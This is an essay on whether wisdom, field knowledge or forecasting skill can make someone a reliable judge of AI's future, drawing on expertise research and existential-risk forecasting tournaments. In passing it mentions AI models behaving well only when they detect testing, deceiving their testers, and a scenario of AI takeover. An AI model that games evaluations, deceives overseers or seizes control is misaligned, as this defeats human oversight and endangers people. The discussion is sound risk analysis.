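Swartwood borrows a list from the researcher Caroline Zsambok to describe the decisions in which psychologists have studied experts. Experts in these areas face badly defined problems, uncertain and changing conditions, competing goals, time pressure, high stakes and several other players, and their actions change the situation they have to deal with next.

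Decisions about AI have all of these features. People disagree about whether the main problem is accidents, unemployment or the concentration of power. A government that wants new medicines soon may also want developers to test their systems for longer. If it restricts its own companies, foreign companies may speed up, which could make the restriction look foolish. Ministers have to decide before the evidence is complete, because the technology keeps changing while they wait.

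Decisions about AI, unlike most decisions in firefighting, can also involve disagreement about what counts as a good outcome. A fire commander and her critics may argue about tactics, but they agree that it is better if the residents get out and the house is still standing. Two people could agree that AI will do most of the work and everybody will live comfortably on a state income, yet disagree about whether that would mean things had gone well. It is hard to judge whether a person has lived well for the same reason. In this respect, judging AI is more like Swartwood's domain of wisdom than like the domains in which psychologists have found experts.

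Robert Nozick's account of wisdom also supports this view. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says a wise person needs to know, among other things, the most important goals in life, the dangers that threaten them, how to recognize and avoid those dangers, what cannot be achieved, when to take a long-term view, and how hard facts and institutions can be to change. Nozick was not writing about AI, but a government would want an adviser on AI to know nearly all of these things.

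The argument from structure, then, is as follows:

1. In areas where choices are complex and hard to carry out, people who reliably decide well very probably do so by means of Swartwood's five abilities.
2. Decisions about AI are complex and hard to carry out.
3. Therefore, anyone who reliably decides well about AI very probably does so by means of the five abilities.

Since these decisions also call for all-things-considered judgment, the skill in question would be wisdom or a part of it.

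Premise 2 seems clearly true, and premise 1 is Swartwood's own. But the conclusion, like his, does not establish that there are any good judges of AI, because a difficult domain may need a skill that nobody can acquire. Stock picking has most of the features on Zsambok's list, but Swartwood names stockbroking, along with historical forecasting, as an area where people do not get better at recognizing good decisions intuitively because they lack adequate feedback. He notes that a suitable formula or rule of thumb usually does better than a supposed expert in such areas.

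It is also unclear how far wisdom in one part of life carries over to another. A woman may reliably know how to comfort a dying relative or calm an angry colleague but have no idea what to do about a treaty. A few good briefings seem unlikely to be enough, because she would still have no experience of similar situations to draw on, though a defender of the argument could reply that she lacks only information. The most likely candidates for wisdom about AI are therefore people who have both the broad concerns of a wise person and long experience of public decisions, such as someone who has negotiated arms treaties or run a drug regulator during an epidemic.

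### Advising a government on a slowdown

Suppose several governments propose a treaty to slow the development of frontier AI models, the most capable models at any given time. For three years, nobody could use more computing power to train a model than developers used for the largest existing ones. Supporters want to give researchers time to make the systems safer. Opponents say the treaty would delay medical advances and let countries that cheated overtake those that didn't. The prime minister of a medium-sized country, which has one AI company and buys most of its AI from abroad, asks an adviser whether to back the treaty.

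The adviser needs specialists from the start. Machine-learning researchers can tell her whether better algorithms would keep AI improving despite the limit. Engineers can estimate how likely inspectors are to notice a secret training run. Economists can estimate the cost of delay, and diplomats may know which governments are serious about signing.

Her intuitive ability helps her see what sort of situation this is. If she has worked on arms control, she may notice at once that the draft exempts military laboratories and that the country with the most advanced models wrote it. She has seen leading countries try to lock in their lead before, so she asks what the other countries would get in return. A newcomer might notice only the draft's admirable aims. But no government has experience of an international slowdown in AI training, so she has fewer patterns to go by than a commander at a bedroom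 fire, and some of them will mislead her. If the treaty reminds her of limits on nuclear warheads, an engineer should point out that a trained AI model is far easier to copy than a warhead.

She must therefore rely mostly on her ability to deliberate. She would probably begin by asking whether yes and no are the only options. Her country could sign on condition that inspectors may enter military laboratories, or join for one year with an option to renew. She would then imagine how each option could go wrong. If another country cheats and the inspectors take eighteen months to find out, can her country leave the treaty, and will its only AI company still exist? Specialists can answer many of the questions this raises.

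As with the legislator's bill, they cannot tell her how to weigh deaths from AI accidents against deaths from diseases that AI would have helped to cure. She can reflect on this as Gandhi did on the calf. Suppose she is drawn to the principle that a government must never expose its citizens to a risk of mass death. If she is sure that governments are sometimes right to license nuclear power stations despite that risk, her principle is too strict. She then has to ask which risks a government may take and for what benefits.

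Her meta-cognitive ability lets her tell which of her impressions to trust. She has dealt with many treaty sponsors, so her suspicion of this one deserves some weight. She has no comparable experience behind her hunch about what AI models will be able to do in three years, and she should leave that question to people who study it. If she has just watched a frightening demonstration of an AI system, she should allow for its effect on her. She also has to recognize when another month of analysis would leave her country too late to influence the text.

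Then she needs self-regulative ability to deliver advice that may be unwelcome. Carlsmith describes Berlin as a man who could see both sides of every issue, had close friends at both ends of politics and hated to provoke any of them. In letters to friends, Berlin lamented his own timidity. An adviser with that temperament might understand the treaty perfectly and still write a memo too vague to use. She could protect herself by settling on her conclusion before she finds out what the prime minister wants to hear. Technical specialists cannot do this for her, and some of them have the same problem because their employers would gain or lose by the treaty.

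Self-cultivation ability will matter more for her next memo than for this one. She can write down what she expects to happen and why, and later compare it with what happened. She can study how earlier agreements on technology failed, which is roughly how Clausewitz thought theory should be used. She can also ask a machine-learning researcher to teach her enough to tell when two specialists really disagree and when they are using the same word differently.

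If the prime minister skipped the adviser and had the specialists meet and vote, they would be voting on a question outside all of their fields, and each would rely on whatever general judgment he or she had. A chairman who kept them from doing this badly would need much the same abilities as the adviser. But the example does not show that anyone could have these abilities to a high degree when it comes to AI.

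### What wisdom can contribute when the odds are disputed

Many people would first want the adviser to tell them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. That is a prediction, and wisdom concerns conduct. No account of what we have reason to do includes the probability that an AI system will escape human control. Two people could be equally honest, thoughtful and good at running their lives, yet one could put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent and the other at 1 percent. At least one of them would be badly wrong, but we wouldn't think that person less wise. If whether AI will go well is mainly a question about what will happen, this is a serious objection to looking for a wise judge.

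One might answer that wise people are good at prediction too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wise people can accurately predict what will be good for themselves and others. Berlin goes further and thinks Bismarck succeeded because he could use his experience "to guess successfully how things would turn out", in particular how various groups of Germans, Frenchmen and Italians would react.

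This is plausible for some predictions. Whether the treaty would make anyone safer depends partly on whether the other governments would keep to it, and an experienced diplomat might well judge that better than a computer scientist. But it also depends on what larger AI models would do, and knowing how Frenchmen react does not help predict that.

Even for predictions about people, Berlin's evidence is weak. He credits successful statesmen with good judgment, but some would have succeeded by luck. He admits that luck plays a part and says that men of good judgment seem to have rather more of it. We would expect the same pattern if people tend to call lucky statesmen judicious. He also praises Napoleon for understanding his material, although Napoleon lost most of an army by invading Russia.

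The better reply is that although wisdom does not give us the odds that AI will go well, it helps us judge which outcomes are good, how to weigh specialists who disagree, and what to do in the meantime.

Let *C* be the cost of the slowdown, including the benefits it delays, *H* the harm of a catastrophe, and *d* the amount by which the slowdown would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. If the government wants the best expected result, it should back the slowdown when *d* × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose one specialist puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent, and both think the slowdown would remove a fifth of the risk. Then *d* is 2 percentage points for the first and 0.02 percentage points for the second.

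Neither specialist can say how much worse a catastrophe would be than the slowdown. If the adviser thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad, the slowdown's expected benefit is 20 times its harm on the first specialist's figures but only a fifth of its harm on the second's, so the two sets of figures support opposite advice. Neither set supports the slowdown if she thinks a catastrophe would be less than 50 times as bad, and both do if she thinks it would be more than 5,000 times as bad. In those cases her values settle the matter, whichever specialist is right. Between 50 and 5,000, wisdom about values is not enough, because the right advice also depends on the odds.

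She might still be able to act without deciding which specialist is right. Suppose she settles on 1,000 and gives each of them some weight. The slowdown is then worth backing if she gives the pessimist more than about 4 percent. This helps because it is much easier to decide that a competent pessimist deserves some weight than to decide whether he is correct. But that weight is her probability that the pessimist is right, so she is still making a prediction. She also has to decide who counts as competent. If she gave 5 percent to everyone with an alarming theory, she would end up backing every burdensome precaution proposed. To exclude cranks, she needs to know something about the field or know whom to ask.

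The other way to act while the odds are disputed is for the government to take steps it can reverse and watch what happens. The Vatican recommends this for AI in general, and Vallor's emphasis on flexibility suggests something similar. The advice is sensible for most uses of AI, since a school can drop an AI tutor if it finds that its pupils learn less. It is much less helpful if the danger is an irreversible catastrophe, because by the time the effects are clear, it is too late to respond. We need a prediction to know which of these situations we are in.

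Judgments that look like matters of value can also depend on unstated predictions. The Vatican's note briefly discusses the idea that AI might threaten humanity's survival. It says that this danger deserves serious attention but that misuse by people with bad intentions is the more immediate and pressing concern, and it cites past atrocities in support. Someone who expected AI systems to slip out of human control within a few years would reject this ranking, however wise it sounds, and the history of human cruelty would not show that she was mistaken.

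Anyone who gives this reply concedes that wise people, as such, have no special authority on how likely a catastrophe is, and that they have to rely on others when a decision depends on that. Horcher, discussing Berlin, compares the practical wisdom of the person who acts in politics with that of the viewer, such as a historian or a commentator. The case for consulting a wise judge of AI is much stronger for those who act, such as a legislator with a vote or a prime minister considering a treaty. Someone who only wants to know how things will turn out has less reason to consult one, and might do better with a researcher or a forecaster.

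## The case for field knowledge or forecasting skill instead

Researchers and forecasters can each claim to be the best judges of how AI will go. Someone who trusts researchers can argue that people disagree about AI mainly because most of them do not know the facts. Someone who trusts forecasters can reply that knowledgeable people often predict badly, and that prediction is a general ability we can measure.

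### Judging outside one's field

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers ran studies and found otherwise, he accused them of fraud and careless science. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) uses Pauling to illustrate a common mistake, in which an expert in one field passes judgment in another where he lacks expertise. On Ballantyne's account, an expert has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Someone who realizes she lacks either has a reason to be less confident, even if she has found no flaw in her own argument.

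Suppose a retired diplomat, wise by any ordinary standard, is sure that AI systems will stay under human control. Ballantyne considers three defenses for people who, like her, trespass on a field outside their expertise. She could say that machine learning contains nothing relevant to her view, as most of us would say of astrology, but she would need to know a good deal of machine learning to justify that. She could say that her own evidence settles the matter, but then it would be odd that informed people still disagree. Or she could say that her skill in weighing evidence carries over from diplomacy to AI.

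The third defense is the one a believer in practical wisdom would choose, and Ballantyne spends the most time on it. He reports that psychologists often find that skills don't carry over, even between tasks that look alike. Children in Brazil who could do sums while selling food in the street could not do similar sums with pencil and paper at school. In another study, historians interpreted conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution much better than high school students did, and the specialists in American history did best. So some skill transfers, but less as the tasks become less alike. Ballantyne concludes that a trespasser should doubt her skill has transferred until she has a record of good judgments in the new field. He adds that general advice such as "consider both sides" is little help to people who don't know enough to work out the other side's best explanation.

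This is a strong argument against the retired diplomat, since some questions about AI are technical. For instance, a model might behave well in tests only because it detected that it was being tested. Judging how likely that is requires knowing how developers train and test models, which experience with people doesn't teach.

Many people who know the field are worried. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people, including many leading AI scientists, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the statement and reports that Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in computer science, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put it at 10 to 25 percent.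 Amodei's warning seems more credible because stricter rules might hurt his company, although warning that a product is powerful can also advertise it.

Surveys include researchers who have not made public statements. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

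Individual researchers disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, and 99.9 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, as eminent in the field as Hinton, thinks the probability is effectively zero. If field knowledge were enough to answer the question, people with this much of it should agree far more closely.

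A defender of field knowledge could say that these people are experts in the wrong field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Perhaps we should count only the people who know those ideas well, but they would probably be more worried than the wider group whether or not the danger is real, because few people spend a career studying a danger they think is imaginary.

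Ballantyne's argument also applies to AI researchers. He calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. His example is the question of what killed the dinosaurs, which takes paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will go well takes at least machine learning, economics, political science and some ethics. A computer scientist who gives a probability of human extinction is therefore trespassing on several fields, including the study of how governments behave in a crisis.

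Ballantyne suggests three ways to avoid this. Researchers can learn the other fields, though few have time. They can give confident answers only to narrower questions, or make their claims conditional. For example, an engineer could say that if inspectors cannot enter military laboratories, they will miss large training runs. Or researchers can work with colleagues from the other fields who can check their conclusions. Ballantyne favors working together because he suspects that we have to trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, and that perhaps we should never do so alone.

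The best version of the field-knowledge view therefore has a group of specialists judge AI's future together, each responsible for their own part. This is much more plausible than trusting computer scientists with everything. But Ballantyne compares such a group to people around a jigsaw puzzle who disagree about what the picture is, and he expects them to need guidance. Whoever guides them is making an all-things-considered judgment, and his argument gives no reason to think this person should be one of the specialists.

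### Tetlock and the scoring of predictions

For about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. His results, published in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), are the best-known reason to doubt that specialists can predict. On average, their predictions were little better than chance and worse than simple formulas that extended past trends. Specialists in a region predicted events there no better than well-informed outsiders did. Their style of thinking mattered more than their knowledge. Foxes, who draw on many small ideas, were more accurate than hedgehogs, who explain everything by one big idea. Tetlock took these labels from Isaiah Berlin, who also described statesmen of good judgment as distrusting grand theories.

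Tetlock then helped run a team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that tracking everyone's accuracy let the organizers pick out people who did substantially better than the rest. The best of them became known as superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) summarizes this research as finding that superforecasters are rare and consistently beat even the averaged predictions of a crowd, and that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly in their own areas.

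The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, we take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Her score is the average over all her questions, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Some tournaments add the squared error for the event's not happening, which doubles every score.)

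Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast two events, of which only the first happens. Anna gives them probabilities of 90 percent and 70 percent, so her errors are 0.1 and 0.7. Their squares are 0.01 and 0.49, and her score is the average, 0.25. Ben gives probabilities of 70 percent and 40 percent, so his squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16 and his score is 0.125. Anna was closer on the first event, but squaring gives large errors more weight, and she scored no better than if she had said 50 percent both times.

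Forecasters also cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. If Anna believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her report does not affect the second term, and the first is smallest when she reports what she believes. Over many questions, the Brier score rewards calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

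Superforecasters therefore have a record of expert performance in Ericsson's sense, which neither AI researchers nor supposedly wise people have. A defender of forecasting can add that a forecaster does not need to know machine learning herself. She can read what Bengio and LeCun say, notice how often similar warnings and reassurances have turned out right, and use their testimony to estimate a probability, a kind of task she has practiced many times. But *AIA Forecaster* also warns that superforecasters who do well in one domain do not necessarily do well in others. By Ballantyne's standard, they need a record on AI.

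### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the Institute. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and most of the others in dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, and later argued with the other group. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and could win money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations.

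The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, gives the median probabilities that AI would cause each:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
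| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap came from different expectations about whether very capable AI would arrive at all, but the two groups disagreed just as clearly about what such AI would do. In a survey after the tournament, participants assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1 percent, and the AI experts' was 6 percent.

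Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing each clue rationally. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their existing views when there is little risk of being embarrassed by the facts. Two findings support this explanation. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The explanation also applies to the superforecasters, who had earned their title on questions whose answers would soon be known.

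The medians may also depend on who took part. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Many members of the effective altruism movement worry about AI, and about 42 percent of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may therefore have been more worried about AI than AI experts in general.

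No one can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organizers tried reciprocal scoring instead, in which participants also predicted what the others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The five best-scoring AI experts had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, against 3 percent for all the AI experts. This would support the superforecasters' estimates if people who predict opinions well also predict the distant future well, which nobody has shown. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters scored higher mainly by predicting one another's answers, and that they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

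Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the dangers. People can accept very different odds and still choose the same action, as the prime minister's adviser might with the slowdown treaty.

### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts,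 but it still did not beat the trend formula.

The two groups differed more on AI itself. Language models did much better than most participants had expected on three standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. In July 2025 AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school students. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent, forecasts that would earn Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, both very poor. Across the four outcomes, experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

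This is modest evidence for field knowledge. It would be stronger if the experts had also done better on other technologies, but they did not. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters were also closer on the cost of green hydrogen. They seem to have been more skeptical of rapid technical change in general, which helped them with hydrogen but hurt them with AI. If so, general optimism about technology may explain the experts' advantage on AI as much as their knowledge does.

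Evidence from another contest favors field knowledge more clearly. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of scores on AI tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, superforecasters by the widest margins. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt and the combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated. So field knowledge helped, but a well-combined crowd forecast from amateurs did as well as a specialist.

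Forecasters can also overestimate AI progress. In April 2025 a group that included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but that progress on the measures they could quantify had been about 65 percent as fast as in the story. They deserve credit for making claims specific enough to grade, although they did the grading themselves. The grades also concern only speed. In 2026 nobody could yet grade the story's two endings, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which people keep control. Which ending happens depends on what a company and the government decide to do when they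 find signs that their AI system is deceiving them.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer questions every month. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both give an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

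Superforecasters on this panel no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. Since the summer of 2025, both groups have raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. New evidence seems to have brought the groups closer together on this question, which four months of argument in 2022 had not done.

Experts and superforecasters may still expect too little of AI. The panel forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with an 80 percent success rate by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR, which makes these measurements, added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

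AI systems have since gained on human forecasters. In September 2026 two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate competition, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

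These results support the claim that forecasting is a general skill, since the same systems do well on questions about many subjects. They also make it less likely that the best forecasters of AI's future will be people. But they concern ordinary questions about whether something will happen. Governments usually need conditional forecasts, such as how likely an accident would be if they signed a treaty and if they didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse. The experts its author consulted thought AI systems were still worse at this than the top superforecasters.

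### Why short questions may not settle the long one

In the 2022 tournament, the Institute found no connection between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how worried they were about the long-run risks. Every correlation was close to zero, so accuracy about the next two years did not help identify whose views about 2100 to believe.

One reason may be that the two camps hardly disagree about the near future. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasters most and least worried about AI, it found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run questions. If both camps expect much the same things by 2030, we cannot use what happens by then to judge which of them to trust. The Institute looked for more useful questions in a follow-up study in April and May 2023. It asked eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find questions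 with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the skeptics at 0.12 percent.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes people who disagree about rare events. Suppose one person gives human extinction a probability of 3 percent and another gives it 0.38 percent, as the median AI expert and the median superforecaster did. If extinction does not occur, their scores on that question are 0.0009 and about 0.00001. Ordinary errors in the rest of their records would hide that difference, and if extinction does occur, nobody will be left to compare the scores. Estimates of small probabilities also depend on the answer format. When the Institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than those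 who answered in percentages. One of its employees thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but nobody had tested this.

A third difficulty is that the simple formulas did so well. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so a person could have built a good record by assuming that little would change. That assumption is usually sensible, but we want to know whether AI will break the pattern, and a record built on assuming that patterns hold is poor evidence that someone can tell when they will fail. The superforecasters' performance on questions about AI tests suggests that this worry is justified.

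Tetlock shares much of this caution. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to forecasting existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for long-run outcomes. Their complaint applies to learning as well as scoring, since forecasters improve by finding out that they were wrong.

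The next large set of answers from the 2022 tournament will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. The answer will be some evidence of who understands the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence of whether AI is going well, since AGI could arrive by 2030 and make people's lives much better or much worse.

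"Going well" is also hard to turn into a question that anyone could score. In the 2026 panel, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. In 20 years we could count jobs, deaths and incomes. But two forecasters who had correctly predicted that people would be richer and lonelier could still disagree about whether the effect was positive, and we couldn't settle that by scoring their forecasts.

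## Whether the skill can be learned without clear feedback

Forecasters, chess players and nurses get better by finding out when they were wrong. Nobody knows yet how AI will turn out, and by the time people do, it will be too late to use the result for practice. A skeptic can therefore argue that nobody, including wise people, researchers and forecasters, could have learned to judge AI's future. This is the best argument that nobody can judge AI's future both well and better than other people.

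### When experience makes people skilled

Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders decide, spent much of his career admiring expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his showing how intuition goes wrong. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Klein and Kahneman expected to disagree when they began working together, but they agreed about most of what mattered.

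Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that people develop reliable intuition only under two conditions. The environment must have stable relationships between signs a person could notice and what happens next. The person must also have a good opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care work under both conditions. Researchers found some who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew, but interviewers identified the signs they had relied on, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A regular environment can also be uncertain. Good poker players often lose hands they were right to bet on, but they win more over time, so they can learn.

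Firefighters who enter a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding on its steel frame are in a worse position. The steel will behave in a regular way, but they have had no chance to learn what to look for. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting is worse still, because there is almost nothing to learn. If the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, they argue, the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

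Judgment about AI's future seems to fail these conditions in several ways. There may be stable relationships between how developers train a system and how it behaves once it is far more capable than its users, but nobody has seen enough such systems to learn them. Other parts of the outcome may depend on who happens to be running a company or a government in a particular year, and practice would not help anyone predict that.

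Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them and his predictions came true. Someone who warns about AI can have the opposite problem. If she says a system is unsafe and its developers fix the fault, nothing goes wrong and her warning looks like a false alarm. She might learn to give fewer warnings when she ought to give more.

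People could still feel that they had the skill without having it. Confidence often comes from how neatly a person's information fits together, which has little to do with how good the information is. Many professionals are also skilled at one part of their work and not at another. A financial analyst may be good at judging how a company will do but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein say that such people often get good feedback on short-term judgments, but that feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An AI engineer who correctly predicts every week how a change in training will affect a model's test scores has earned her confidence about test scores. It would be natural but mistaken for her to feel as confident about how AI will go over the next twenty years.

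This argument has two limits. First, Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and the prime minister's adviser on the slowdown treaty had to rely mostly on slow deliberation. But deliberation has a similar problem, because a person can reason carefully for years and still reason badly if she never finds out which of her methods work. Second, Kahneman and Klein wrote before the tournaments that identified superforecasters, which showed that some people can reliably predict political events when the answers come soon. This result does not undermine their view of long-range forecasts. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus among researchers that expertise in making decisions exists but emerges only under conditions we can specify.

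Swartwood accepts that the intuitive part of any expertise requires feedback that reliably indicates how good a decision was, is fairly clear and quick, and can change how a person thinks and feels. He thinks nobody gets such feedback in historical forecasting. Predicting what will probably happen with AI over several decades is historical forecasting, so on his account experience does not give anyone reliable hunches about it. A defender of the expert skill model could concede this and still claim that people can learn which outcomes are good and what to do now. Daniel Jacobson's objection to the model threatens that claim too.

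### Jacobson's objection

Jacobson (2005), in *Seeing by Feeling*, accepts that people can become skilled at a single virtue such as kindness. What he considers "not a plausible human skill" is the ability to see what to do when virtues seem to conflict. Swartwood reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. If wisdom is an expert skill, then practice and experience must give some people, at least, a good chance of acquiring it.
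2. They have that chance only if they can get sufficient feedback on their decisions about what to do, all things considered.
3. They cannot get such feedback.
4. Therefore, wisdom is not an expert skill.

The first premise is part of what we mean by an expert skill, and the research on expertise supports the second. The third depends on where the feedback could come from. Suppose you discover that a friend has broken the rules at work, and you can either keep quiet or report her and put her job at risk. If you keep quiet, you may feel relieved or guilty, depending on your upbringing, and your colleagues may praise your loyalty or despise your cowardice, depending on the office. These reactions will affect what you do next time, whether or not you chose rightly. Swartwood compares learning this way to trying to master chess guided only by the shouts of the audience.

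Jacobson argues that even if there are right answers about how to live, nobody has a way of learning to see them.

People who judge AI for a living often have an audience that rewards certain reactions. Suppose an engineer at an AI company and a campaigner for stricter laws both read that a new model has deceived its testers. The engineer's colleagues dismiss alarming headlines, and the campaigner's friends share them. After ten years, both have quick, strong and opposite reactions to such news. Thousands of small signs of approval have made those reactions feel like experience, but neither person has learned from that approval what deceptive models will do.

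### Replies that fail

Swartwood argues that we can't show that wisdom can be learned just by pointing to people we consider wise, because people can seem to be experts without being any better than the rest of us. One objection is that we know there are great jazz musicians without knowing what feedback made them great, and could know there are wise people in the same way. But while we can sometimes tell that a particular decision was wise, it is much harder to tell that someone decides well reliably. Where we can't check that directly, we need to explain how anyone could have learned to do it. Similarly, if a commentator has made a few impressive remarks about AI, we still need to explain how they could have learned to judge it reliably.

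Guidance from wise people can explain how others become wise only if wise people exist, which Jacobson's argument puts in doubt, and it leaves open how the teachers learned. The learner also has to find wise teachers. If she can pick them out accurately, she already has the sort of feedback that Jacobson says is missing. Otherwise, she will find a good teacher only by luck. A veteran of arms negotiations could teach a young AI adviser a great deal about treaties, but he has no experience of advanced AI to pass on.

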